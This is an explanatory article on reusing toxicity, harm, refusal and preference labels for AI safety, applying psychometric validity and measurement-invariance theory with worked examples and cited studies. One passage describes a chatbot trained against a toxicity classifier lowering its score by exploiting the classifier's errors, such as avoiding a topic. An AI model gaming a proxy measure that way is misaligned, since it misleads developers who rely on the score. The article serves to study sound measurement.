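# Reusing safety labels: when harm, toxicity and preference labels keep their meaning in a new setting

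## What a safety label records and what happens when it is reused

A safety label is a recorded judgement that a text, an AI system's answer or an action is toxic, harmful, a refusal, or the worse of two options. Publishers, AI companies and researchers collect these labels in large numbers to filter online comments and to train and test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

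Psychologists call the property that a label is meant to capture, such as toxicity, a construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, the way one can count the words in a comment, so people build an instrument to measure it. The instrument consists of a question, guidelines, raters (or a model in their place), a scale and a threshold, and its output is the label.

Labels are often reused after the original project ends. For example, one team collects judgements about newspaper comments, and some years later another team uses them to evaluate a chatbot. Researchers in psychological testing have long asked whether measurements like these keep their meaning in a new setting, and much of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from their field.

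### From a comment to a label

Take an invented dataset. In 2018 a research group draws 10,000 comments at random from the websites of American newspapers. Five US raters read each comment on its own and mark it toxic or not toxic. A one-page guideline defines a toxic comment as one so rude or disrespectful that it could drive people out of the discussion. The votes fall like this:

| Raters who marked the comment toxic | Comments |
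|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 7,400 |
| 1 of 5 | 1,200 |
| 2 of 5 | 600 |
| 3 of 5 | 400 |
| 4 of 5 | 250 |
| 5 of 5 | 150 |

The group calls a comment toxic when at least three of its five raters do. That gives 800 toxic comments, or 8%.

Civil Comments is a public archive of about two million comments from a defunct news-commenting platform. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) used 1.25 million of them, most with four raters each, and counted a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters did. By this rule, 7.6% of the comments were toxic.

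The group that builds a labelled dataset makes choices at every step that could have led to different labels, starting with which comments to sample. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, studied personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Only 0.9% of the 37,611 comments in their random sample were attacks, which was too few to train a classifier. They therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, of which 16.9% were attacks. This raised the share of attacks in the combined set to 11.7%, which is sensible for training but does not show how common attacks are in Wikipedia's discussions.

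Wulczyn and colleagues chose the wording of their question to raters by testing several versions on 1,000 comments and keeping the one on which raters agreed most. This is a reasonable rule, but the wording that produces the most agreement may not be the closest to Wikipedia's definition of a personal attack.

Guidelines can matter even more than wording. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.20 in the group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and 0.78 in the group that applied detailed written criteria for hate speech. A third group, asked the same question as the second but given only a short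 definition, scored 0.15. Röttger and colleagues call the first approach descriptive, because it surveys what people believe, and the second prescriptive, because it has people apply one belief that someone else wrote down. Either approach can produce a column headed "hateful", but what the column means depends on which one was used. The higher kappa shows that people can apply the detailed criteria consistently, but it doesn't show that the criteria are right about hate.

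A safety label also depends on what the raters see. The original Civil Comments raters judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to, and they labelled 7.2% of one set of replies toxic. Other raters later judged the same replies with the preceding comment in view and, according to Yue, labelled 1.2% toxic. Because the raters also changed, context may not explain the whole drop, but the two sets of labels are not interchangeable.

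The last steps are aggregating the votes and applying a threshold. In the invented dataset, a threshold of two votes would give 1,400 toxic comments and a threshold of five would give 150, from identical answers. Another option is to keep the fraction of votes instead of applying a threshold. Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers both ways, and those trained on fractions were better even at predicting the majority's answer. A threshold can also produce a wrong label when the underlying scores are in the right order. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) showed models two photographs, one taken from above a rail yard and one on the track itself, with a user asking how to photograph moving trains. One small model gave "unsafe" a probability of 8.5% for the yard and 26.9% for the track. It correctly ranked the track as less safe, but it labeled both scenes safe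 because the label changes at 50%.

### Kinds of label and the systems built from them

The 10,000 comments carry toxicity labels, which describe a text's tone, such as whether it is insulting, threatening or contemptuous. Harm and refusal labels are used mostly for chatbots. They record whether a request seeks something dangerous, whether the answer provides it, and whether the model declined. These labels are easy to confuse. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the labels on about 6,000 prompts with labels on the answers from seven models. The two labels agreed in 50.46% of 41,944 prompt-answer pairs. The source datasets had labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the pairs contained a harmful answer, mostly because the models answered malicious prompts safely. Some of the mismatch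 arose because the source datasets defined "malicious" differently. It meant a harmful instruction in one and a prompt injection (text that tries to hijack the model's instructions) in two others.

A pairwise preference label records which of two answers to the same question a rater thought was better. It does not record whether either answer is good, toxic or harmful. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, participants chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

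The simplest system people build from these labels is a classifier, a program trained to predict the label for new text. Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier did about as well as the combined answers of three crowd workers, and they ran it on all 63 million English Wikipedia discussion comments.

A guard model is a classifier that marks a chatbot's prompts, answers or actions as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one built by the Qwen Team, which had several of the company's own LLMs vote on labels under a written policy, with a small hand-labelled set as reference. The guard has a middle category, "controversial", which the user can count as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose). Switching the largest version from strict to loose lowered its F1 score, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, from 91.4 to 76.0 on one set of labelled prompts but raised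 it from 68.8 to 81.3 on another, because the people who labelled the two sets had different thresholds for calling a prompt unsafe.

Preference labels feed reward models, which give each answer a number so that developers can train or select other models by it. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

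$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. A one-point lead gives an option a 73% chance of being chosen. Adding ten points to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls a reward model a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

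An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that receives the rater's question in its instructions and produces the label. Mishra and colleagues used one for all their answer labels after checking its labels against those of two people on 1,050 pairs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Many safety benchmarks score models by counting labels. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure.

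### Six ways to reuse 10,000 comments

Suppose the research group publishes its labels, and six other teams download them. Each changes one thing.

A team studying hate speech reuses the 800 toxic comments as examples of hate speech. The comments and votes haven't changed, but the label now stands for a different concept. "Your editor is an idiot who can't spell" is rude enough to be toxic under the guideline, but it doesn't attack anyone's religion or race. Anyone who reuses a label under a different definition inherits disputes like this. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed the cases that benchmarks labelled harmful and its guard model labelled safe, and judged 77% of the benchmark labels wrong under the model's own written policy. The developers were assessing their own model, so the figure may be generous, but it suggests how much of an "error rate" can come from a difference in definition.

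The next team, in 2026, cites the labels as evidence of what American newspaper readers find toxic now. Only the date has changed, but that can matter because a nickname for a politician can turn from a joke into a slur, or from a slur into a joke, in eight years.

The third reuse keeps the same comments, definition and year but treats the labels as the judgments of different people. A platform assumes that its users, who are mostly younger than the five raters or belong to a minority that the comments discuss, would have voted the same way. It can check this by asking them. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) took 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, many of which mention particular identity groups, to study how a rater's identity affects the label. It reused the texts but collected new labels, which is much safer than reusing both.

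A fourth team trains a classifier on the labels and uses it to score chatbot answers, which differ from the newspaper comments that were labeled. Commenters who mean harm tend to be rude. A chatbot can politely explain how to pick a lock or do something more harmful, and nothing in the 10,000 comments would train a classifier to flag that answer.

The fifth team translates the comments into German and keeps the original labels. Most insults are still insulting in German, but English "you" has to become either *du* or *Sie*, and addressing a stranger as *du* can make a neutral sentence condescending.

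The last team uses the labels to train a chatbot to give answers that the classifier scores as non-toxic. Until now, the classifier measured text that people had written without the classifier in mind. Training pushes the chatbot towards anything that lowers its toxicity score, including behaviour that lowers it only because of the classifier's mistakes. If raters happened to flag many comments about Islam, avoiding the subject works as well as being polite.

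Projects that reuse safety labels usually change several things at once. A company that uses an old English toxicity classifier to score a new chatbot's Hindi answers has changed the date, the language, the content and the raters' relation to the readers. If the scores look odd, it will be hard to tell which change is responsible.

### Why people reuse labels, and why they are often right to

The invented dataset required 50,000 individual judgements. Wulczyn and colleagues collected at least ten per comment and called human labelling of a large corpus prohibitively expensive, which is why people reuse existing data. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and found that 42.6% took at least some of their material from existing ones. Data collected for one kind of system is also reused in another. *TRACE* (2026) lists HH-RLHF, a public preference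 dataset, among the training data for two guard models, ShieldGemma and several versions of Llama Guard.

Besides saving money, reusing labels lets two teams compare their results and lets one team tell whether its model has improved since last year. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how, once Google's free toxicity scorer, Perspective API, was part of well-known benchmarks, results became comparable across studies, which gave the next study a reason to use it too. New labels for every project would fit each project's question better, but they would make it nearly impossible to track changes over time.

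Plenty of reuse is also harmless. If a laboratory wants to know which of two new classifiers better predicts the majority of five US raters on newspaper comments from 2018, the old labels are what it needs. A threat to burn down a reporter's house was toxic in 2018 and still is, in both Ohio and Bavaria. The risk is greater for comments near the threshold. In the table above, 1,000 comments have two or three toxic votes, so one rater's change of mind could flip the label, and half of all the "toxic" comments are among them. A new use that depends on the clear cases can therefore tolerate a good deal of change in raters or date, but a small change in where people draw the line can make the labels unsuitable for measuring the exact share of toxic comments.

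### Unreliable labels and invalid ones

A label can be unreliable or invalid, and the two problems need different remedies. It is unreliable to the extent that repeating the labeling procedure gives different answers. It is invalid for a given purpose if the procedure consistently measures something other than what the label is meant to measure.

Adding raters reduces the effect of careless errors but does not correct a mistaken idea of toxicity that the raters share. Suppose the five raters understand toxicity just as the research group does, but each independently gets one comment in five wrong. The majority is then wrong on 5.8% of comments, and with nine such raters it would be wrong on 2.0%. Now suppose the raters are careful but flag every comment with a swear word in it. They agree perfectly that "Damn good reporting" is toxic, and adding a hundred raters with the same habit would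 not correct the label.

Random error also distorts the measured rate of toxicity. If 8% of comments are truly toxic and the majority vote mislabels 5.8% of toxic comments and 5.8% of non-toxic ones, 12.9% will be labeled toxic. Comparisons between groups are less affected. Yue proves that when errors are unrelated to the groups being compared, they multiply the true difference by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.942 − 0.058 = 0.884. A real gap of eight points between politics and sports comments would appear as about seven, in the same direction. If error rates differ between the groups, the labels can show a gap where none exists.

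Yue found a case of the latter in an LLM labeller, Claude Haiku 5.5. The labeller was very reliable, changing only 2.4% of its verdicts when it labelled a sample again, but it tended to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, it flagged 12.1% of those without a "you" and 50.9% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 5.9% and 10.0%. Replies deep in a thread address people more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the crowd's. The pattern was about as strong where no rater had objected to anything, and rewriting "you" as "they" removed two thirds of the false rise. Both results count against the explanation that the crowd missed hostility that the model caught.

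People's labels are less repeatable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants who saw the same pairs of answers again after three days preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but part of any such preference label is evidently chance. Disagreement between two people is harder to interpret, because it need not be chance. One of Mishra and colleagues' two human raters marked 161 of the 1,050 pairs as harmful, and the other marked 103. The second rater seems simply to have a higher threshold for harm. Averaging over more people like these would give a threshold somewhere in between, without showing that it is the right one.

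Agreement with existing safety labels can overstate how well a model judges danger, because the labels may correlate with irrelevant features of the data. Barrios and Barrios examined a benchmark of 1,200 cases, each pairing an image with a request, in which a model has to decide whether the situation is dangerous. They found that the unsafe images tended to be larger files. A rule that marked images as unsafe based only on whether they had a side longer than 640 pixels matched 82.3% of the labels. Of the seven commercial models they tested, only one clearly did better than this rule.

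## Construct validity: when a label supports a conclusion

If a rule about image size can match most of a benchmark's labels, anyone who wants to use such labels to judge danger needs other evidence that they measure danger. Comparing the labels with a better measure would provide that evidence, but nobody has a measure of toxicity or harm that all sides accept as better.

Psychologists have the same difficulty measuring anxiety and intelligence. Since the 1950s they have discussed it as a problem of construct validity, which is how far evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of its construct. They still disagree about what makes a measure valid, and the answer affects what someone reusing a label has to check.

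### Networks of expected relations

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discuss how to validate a test when no available criterion is fully adequate. They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but it doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might instead measure academic ambition.

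More evidence can separate the two explanations. In the example, the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A test of ambition should have shown the opposite pattern.

Cronbach and Meehl call the whole set of expected relations a nomological network. It links the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe, and the construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. A rough network for toxicity might include the predictions that people leave discussions after toxic comments, that moderators remove toxic comments more often than others, and that the word "you" makes no difference by itself to whether a comment is toxic. Toxicity labels can be tested against each of these predictions and can fail any of them.

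Two people with different networks can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of aggressiveness, which one psychologist takes to mean open assault and another takes to include repressed hostility. The same results can convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it doesn't. So anyone who rejects the test author's theory has to validate the test again. The team in the previous section that reused toxic comments as examples of hate speech is in this position. Evidence that the labels track rudeness would support the original research group's use of them but count against the new use.

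The network also allows a new measure to become more trusted than the one first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and today nobody would correct a thermometer by touching the object. Language models might similarly start by imitating human raters and become more accurate than they are, but consistent labels alone would not show this. The case for thermometers rested on consistent readings and also on how they sharpened other regularities, such as the melting points of materials, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. In Yue's study, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave very consistent toxicity labels but still made errors because of the word "you".

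### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to check part of such a network. Measures of the same property should agree even when they use very different methods (convergent evidence), but they should not agree too closely with measures of other properties (discriminant evidence).

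The procedure requires different methods because the method itself affects the scores. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates may mostly have been rating how much they liked each child.

Suppose the research group from the previous section measures three properties of its 10,000 comments twice. People judge toxicity, count swear words and mark mentions of religious, ethnic and other identity groups. Software does the same with a toxicity classifier that another team trained, a list of swear words and a list of group names. These are the invented correlations between the two:

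| People's measure | Toxicity classifier | Swear-word list | Group-name list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Profanity | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Mentions of identity groups | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The 0.60 for toxicity fails one of Campbell and Fiske's requirements, although it looks respectable on its own. It should be the largest number in both its row and its column, but its column contains a larger one. The classifier's scores correlate more strongly with people's counts of swearing than with their judgements of toxicity. The classifier also gives higher scores to comments that mention identity groups, although people judge those comments to be barely more toxic than the rest.

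We would expect a toxicity classifier's scores to have some correlation with profanity, since swearing at someone is rude. The classifier might be good enough for choosing which comments a moderator reads first. But a researcher who used it to compare comments about Islam with comments about football would probably find a difference in scores that came partly from the group names.

Tests have been rejected before because they correlated too highly with tests of something else. In a 1936 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyse, three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, and between 0.29 and 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so the results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

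A table like this also describes only the texts it was computed from. Chatbot answers rarely contain swearing, so a classifier whose 0.60 comes largely from swear words could do far worse on them. The correlations don't establish measurement invariance either, which here means that a given score represents the same amount of toxicity in comments about different groups.

### What causes the score

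Correlations can't show why a measure works. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a much simpler definition than the network-based one. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

Experiments can test this. If toxicity causes the label, making a comment ruder without changing its subject should change the label, and changing an irrelevant word should not. Yue ran a test of this kind by replacing "you" with "they", and the model's labels failed it.

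Under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the same toxicity classifier could be valid for newspaper comments and useless for ranking chatbots. If two chatbots are equally polite, rudeness cannot cause a difference between their toxicity scores. Any difference must come from chance or from something else the classifier responds to, such as the topics the chatbots discuss.

The other condition, that the attribute exists, is harder to check. Röttger and colleagues' descriptive labels record what people personally find hateful. The cause of such a label lies partly in the reader, so the text may not have a single attribute that all readers detect. Written criteria avoid some of this trouble by defining the attribute as breaking stated rules, but the label then suits only people who want to apply those rules. Cronbach and Meehl's account is less strict because it lets researchers work with a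 loosely defined construct and tighten the definition as evidence comes in, which seems closer to the state of toxicity research.

### Valid for what?

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, treated validity as a property of the meaning people give a score and the actions they base on it. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines a "score" as any coding or summary of consistent behaviour or performance, including ratings and judgements, so his argument also covers safety labels. Messick held that only evidence can show whether a score keeps its meaning across groups and settings.

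Messick describes two ways for a measure to go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or it can reflect something outside it (construct-irrelevant variance). A history exam in difficult English has the second fault, because it gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves. A toxicity label used as a measure of danger has both faults. It misses polite instructions for poisoning someone, and it counts a chatbot's reply as dangerous for quoting a rude song lyric.

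What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, swearing is relevant to whether a comment is civil but mostly irrelevant to whether an answer helps someone build a bomb.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American organisations, similarly defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of test scores for proposed uses. Under this definition, anyone who calls a label valid must say what conclusion it is meant to support and for what use. Smolkowski's commentary on Messick, *Social Consequences of Educational Measures*, adds that developers validate a test for specific purposes and that users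 share that responsibility when they use it for a new one.

That definition comes from the 2014 edition, which has been free to read since 2021, according to the *Testing Standards* page of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), one of the book's three publishers. In June 2024, another publisher, the American Educational Research Association, announced the members of a committee to revise the book (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*). Testing specialists who answered a survey about the revision asked for guidance on AI and machine learning (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*).

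### A news-comment label as a chatbot safety score

The advice to collect evidence for each use is sound, but it doesn't specify which evidence to collect. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complains that the literature of the time let researchers pick whatever evidence was convenient. He proposes writing out every inference between the score and the final decision, along with its assumptions, and then testing the weakest ones.

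Researchers who use this approach often divide the argument into four links: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. The table below applies these links to the invented news-comment labels. The last column shows what else a laboratory would have to establish if it trained a classifier on the labels and used it to decide which of two chatbots to release.

| Link | Assumption in the original use | New evidence for the chatbot score |
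|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from a text to a label | Raters apply the guideline properly, and three votes out of five is a sensible threshold | The classifier flags the chatbot answers that such raters would flag |
| Generalisation: from this sample to others like it | Other raters and other comments from the same websites would give similar results | Other user requests, and repeated answers to the same request, would give a similar rate |
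| Extrapolation: from the test to what matters outside it | Comments labelled toxic really do drive people out of discussions | Chatbots with fewer flagged answers do less harm |
| Decision: from a conclusion to an action | Hiding toxic comments is worth the cost of hiding some harmless ones | Releasing the chatbot with the lower score is better than the alternatives |

Suppose the laboratory draws a separate random sample of 1,000 real user requests for each chatbot. The classifier flags 20 of chatbot A's answers and 40 of chatbot B's, or 2% and 4%.

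The laboratory could check the scoring link by asking five raters to apply the old guideline to a few hundred of the answers. If they mostly agree with the classifier, that link is fairly well supported. Generalisation is also fairly well supported, because the requests are a random sample. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, so chatbot A would probably also have the lower rate on other requests from the same users.

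The toxicity score gives much weaker support for extrapolation to other kinds of harm. Specialists read all 2,000 answers and find dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon, in 15 of A's answers and 5 of B's. All 20 of those answers are polite. A laboratory that relied on the toxicity score would therefore release chatbot A, which is less rude but more dangerous.

Kane advises concentrating effort on the most doubtful parts of the argument. Another 10,000 requests would narrow the confidence interval but would not solve the main problem. Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to decide which students are ready for calculus. Hardly anyone doubts that calculus requires algebra, so more evidence of that would add little. It is much less certain that the college has chosen the right pass mark.

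He also explains why a failed reuse need not discredit the original label. If the college also used the algebra test to place students in science courses, and it predicted their results there badly, the college could drop that use and keep using the test for mathematics placement. The chatbot laboratory can likewise still say that A is less rude than B. A problem at an earlier link is more serious. If raters disagreed with the classifier about which answers were toxic, the laboratory could no longer support even the claim about rudeness.

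Every check rests on further assumptions. The specialists could be wrong about weapons, for example. Kane accepts that checking everything would never end, and proposes treating an assumption as background knowledge unless someone has a specific reason to doubt it. Under that rule, the laboratory would not have to prove again that people can recognise an insult, but it would still have to justify inferring danger from rudeness, because there is an obvious reason to doubt that inference.

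### Do bad consequences make a label invalid?

Kane's last link involves values as well as facts, and psychologists disagree about whether it belongs to validity. Messick included the social consequences of using a score among the evidence for its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015), thinks this confuses what the scores mean with whether to use them for a particular purpose.

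According to Cizek, evidence about what a test's scores mean cannot make up for a lack of evidence about whether to use them, or the reverse. If making a biology exam compulsory for graduation kept more students in school, that would support the requirement, but it wouldn't show that the exam matched the biology curriculum. He also argues that nobody has ever produced the single overall judgement of meaning and use that Messick's definition calls for. An earlier paper by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh similarly treats when and how to use test scores as an ethical question, separate from what validity means.

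Cizek allows one exception. In an experiment that the psychologist Robert Guion described in 1980, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line stood so close to them that the men, who on average had longer arms, were too cramped to move quickly. The men failed more often, and this consequence of the test showed that the measure of "packing speed" was partly a measure of arm length.

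This is closer to Messick's view than it sounds. He also separated the bad consequences of a faulty measure, which he considered a measurement problem, from those of an accurate one, which he considered a social policy problem. Suppose a platform finds that its toxicity filter hides twice as many comments by Muslims as by other users. Both men would want to know whether the hidden comments were toxic. If many were harmless remarks about Islam, the filter is measuring the wrong thing, much as Guion's assembly line did.

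Messick's and Cizek's definitions of validity lead to different judgements when the filter works exactly as its developers intended. On a local news site, for example, tenants might swear about their landlords while the landlords reply in polite legal language. The filter would correctly hide the tenants' comments, and the debate would become one-sided. Under Messick's broad definition, that outcome counts in judging validity, whereas under Cizek's the label is still a good measure of toxicity that the site has used badly.

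Cizek's division is more practical for reused labels because a research group can publish evidence about what its labels mean, but can't defend uses that other people think of years later. Those people have to justify the new uses themselves. Consequences still matter when checking what a label means, since complaints from people whose comments were removed may be the first sign that a filter responds to the wrong thing.

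### Validity in AI evaluation

AI researchers have used these ideas mainly to ask what benchmark results prove. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) count Jacobs and Wallach (2019) among the papers that showed that the field needs validity frameworks. They also discuss Wallach and colleagues (2025), who borrowed a scheme from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. In this scheme, researchers start with a loose background concept, such as harm, define it explicitly, and only then choose a way to measure it. Wallach and colleagues criticize AI evaluations for often combining the last two steps. Someone who downloads the labels without the raters' guideline is unlikely to be able to separate the definition from the measurement.

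Salaudeen and colleagues start with the claim that someone wants to make. Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is fair evidence that a system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

They argue against discarding a measurement just because it fails to capture the broad concept in its title, since it may still support a narrower claim. Narrowing the claim is often the easiest way to keep a reused label useful. The laboratory with the two chatbots needs no new data to replace "safer" with "less rude" in its report, although it would then need another basis for deciding which chatbot to release.

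Benchmark developers often skip this work, judging by Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, which used 29 expert reviewers. Roughly half of the benchmarks test something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and uncontested definition. Only half give reasons for thinking they measure what they are supposed to, and only 16% use statistical tests to compare models. According to the review's project page, 38% reuse existing benchmarks or exams, slightly below the figure in the review itself. Bean and colleagues warn there that such material may be unsuitable and that models may have memorised it.

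Safety benchmarks also tend to leave out much of their construct. In the January 2026 review of 210 benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that 170 (81%) test only risks that researchers had already defined, using prompts or triggers fixed in advance. Only 72 state which risks they leave out. Leaving out risks in this way is what Messick called underrepresentation, and a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence about any danger its developers didn't think of.

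Yu and colleagues also suggest a way to bring benchmark results closer to everyday use. They weight each failure rate by how often people ask for that kind of content:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1-\text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older chatbot, with prevalence estimates from a collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of prompts for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times higher for the latter. Sexual requests are also far more common, at 5.93% of queries against 0.05%. By the formula, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about nine times in 1,000, a difference of roughly 800 times. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, 1.2 in 1,000, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

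The calculation is useful mainly because it makes explicit an extrapolation that is hard to see from the refusal rate alone. It still assumes that the model refuses ordinary users' requests as often as benchmark prompts, and it counts every answered request as equally bad. One answer that helps someone hurt themselves could easily matter more than 800 pieces of erotica. Of the 210 benchmarks, 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the boundaries they set.

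## Measurement invariance: when scores can be compared across groups

Yu and colleagues' comparison of self-harm and sexual requests depends on the refusal label meaning the same thing for both. If the labeller counted a hesitant answer as a refusal when the topic was self-harm but as compliance when the topic was sex, part of the sevenfold gap in failure rates would come from the labeller rather than the chatbot.

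The property that such comparisons need is measurement invariance, and its standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. Let $\xi$ be the level of the construct, $g$ the group, and $F$ the distribution of the score $X$. In the notation of Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an instrument is invariant if

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

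for every level $y$ and every group $g$. In words, things with the same level of the construct get the same spread of scores whichever group they belong to. If you already know how toxic a comment is, learning that it is about Islam and not football tells you nothing more about the label it will receive.

The definition allows groups to have different average scores. If the comments about Islam on some website really are more toxic, an invariant instrument will flag more of them. Equal flag rates can even be a sign of bias, if the instrument underrates toxicity in the more toxic group of comments. A test for invariance has to compare equally toxic comments, which is why Yue looked for the effect of "you" among comments the crowd considered non-toxic.

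In psychology, the groups are usually people who take a test. With safety labels, the text takes the place of the test-taker, and the raters are part of the instrument. The groups might be comments on two topics or answers from two chatbots. The same mathematics applies when two populations of raters judge the same texts, although in that case it is the instrument that changes.

### The factor model and its four levels

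Meredith's definition refers to a construct that nobody can observe, so psychologists test it indirectly, by asking several questions about the same thing and fitting a model to the answers. Suppose the research group with the newspaper comments asks its raters ten questions about each comment, such as how insulting or how contemptuous it is, each on a numerical scale. Psychologists call each question an item. The factor model for one item is

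$$x = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{construct} + \text{error}$$

The intercept is the expected score when the construct is zero, the loading is how many points the score rises for each unit of the construct, and the error covers everything else.

For example, a comment about football and a comment about Islam might both have a toxicity of 1. The loading is 1 for both topics, but the intercept is 2 for football and 3 for Islam. Ignoring error, the football comment scores 3 and the comment about Islam scores 4. The difference comes entirely from the instrument, but someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the comment about Islam was more toxic.

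Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance according to how much of this model is the same in every group:

| Level | What must be equal | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which construct | No comparison of scores yet, only of the general structure |
| Metric (weak) | Loadings as well | Comparing how strongly the construct is related to other things |
| Scalar (strong) | Intercepts as well | Comparing the groups' average levels of the construct |
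| Strict | Error variances as well | Comparing the observed scores directly, including how many pass a threshold |

*An essay on measurement and factorial invariance* gives the requirements for the last three levels. *The latent structure of depressive symptoms*, a study of psychotic illness, explains which comparisons the metric and scalar levels allow.

The football example satisfies metric invariance but not scalar invariance. A two-point gap between two football comments represents the same difference in toxicity as a two-point gap between two comments about Islam. The research group could test whether toxicity drives readers away equally strongly in both kinds of discussion, but it couldn't say which kind is more toxic on average. If the loadings were 1 and 2, a two-point gap would represent twice as large a difference in toxicity in one kind of discussion as in the other.

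Researchers test for invariance by fitting a series of models. At each step they force another set of parameters to be equal across groups and check whether the model fits noticeably worse. For example, *Can Online Academic Integrity Instruction Affect University Students’ Perceptions* compares two cohorts of students in New Zealand. With equal loadings and intercepts, the fit index for the model of students' perceptions fell only from 0.975 to 0.973 (1 is the best possible), so the researchers accepted scalar invariance. In the model of students' behaviour, equal error variances lowered the index by 0.016, so they rejected strict invariance. They still compared the cohorts because they considered the first three levels enough for comparing constructs.

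Others disagree. Wu, Li and Zumbo call strict invariance necessary for comparability, and Meredith argued that fairness requires it. The stricter view suits safety labels better, because most of them depend on a threshold. Suppose every comment in two groups has an expected score of 3, and raters' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group and 1 in the second. A factor model would correctly show that the groups are equally toxic. But a platform that flags every comment scoring above 4 would flag about 2% of the first group and 16% of the second.

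### Yes-or-no labels and differential item functioning

A straight line is a poor model for a yes-or-no label, since a probability can't go above 100%. Item response theory (IRT) uses an S-shaped curve instead. In its two-parameter model, the probability that an item flags a comment is

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the comment's toxicity. The difficulty $b$ is the toxicity at which a flag has a 50% chance, and the discrimination $a$ determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. It is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model of preference labels, with the item's difficulty in place of the rival answer's score.

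Suppose the discrimination is 1 and a comment's toxicity is 0. The chance of a flag is 50% if the difficulty is 0 and 27% if it is 1. An item whose difficulty was 0 for comments about Islam and 1 for comments about football would therefore flag equally toxic comments at very different rates.

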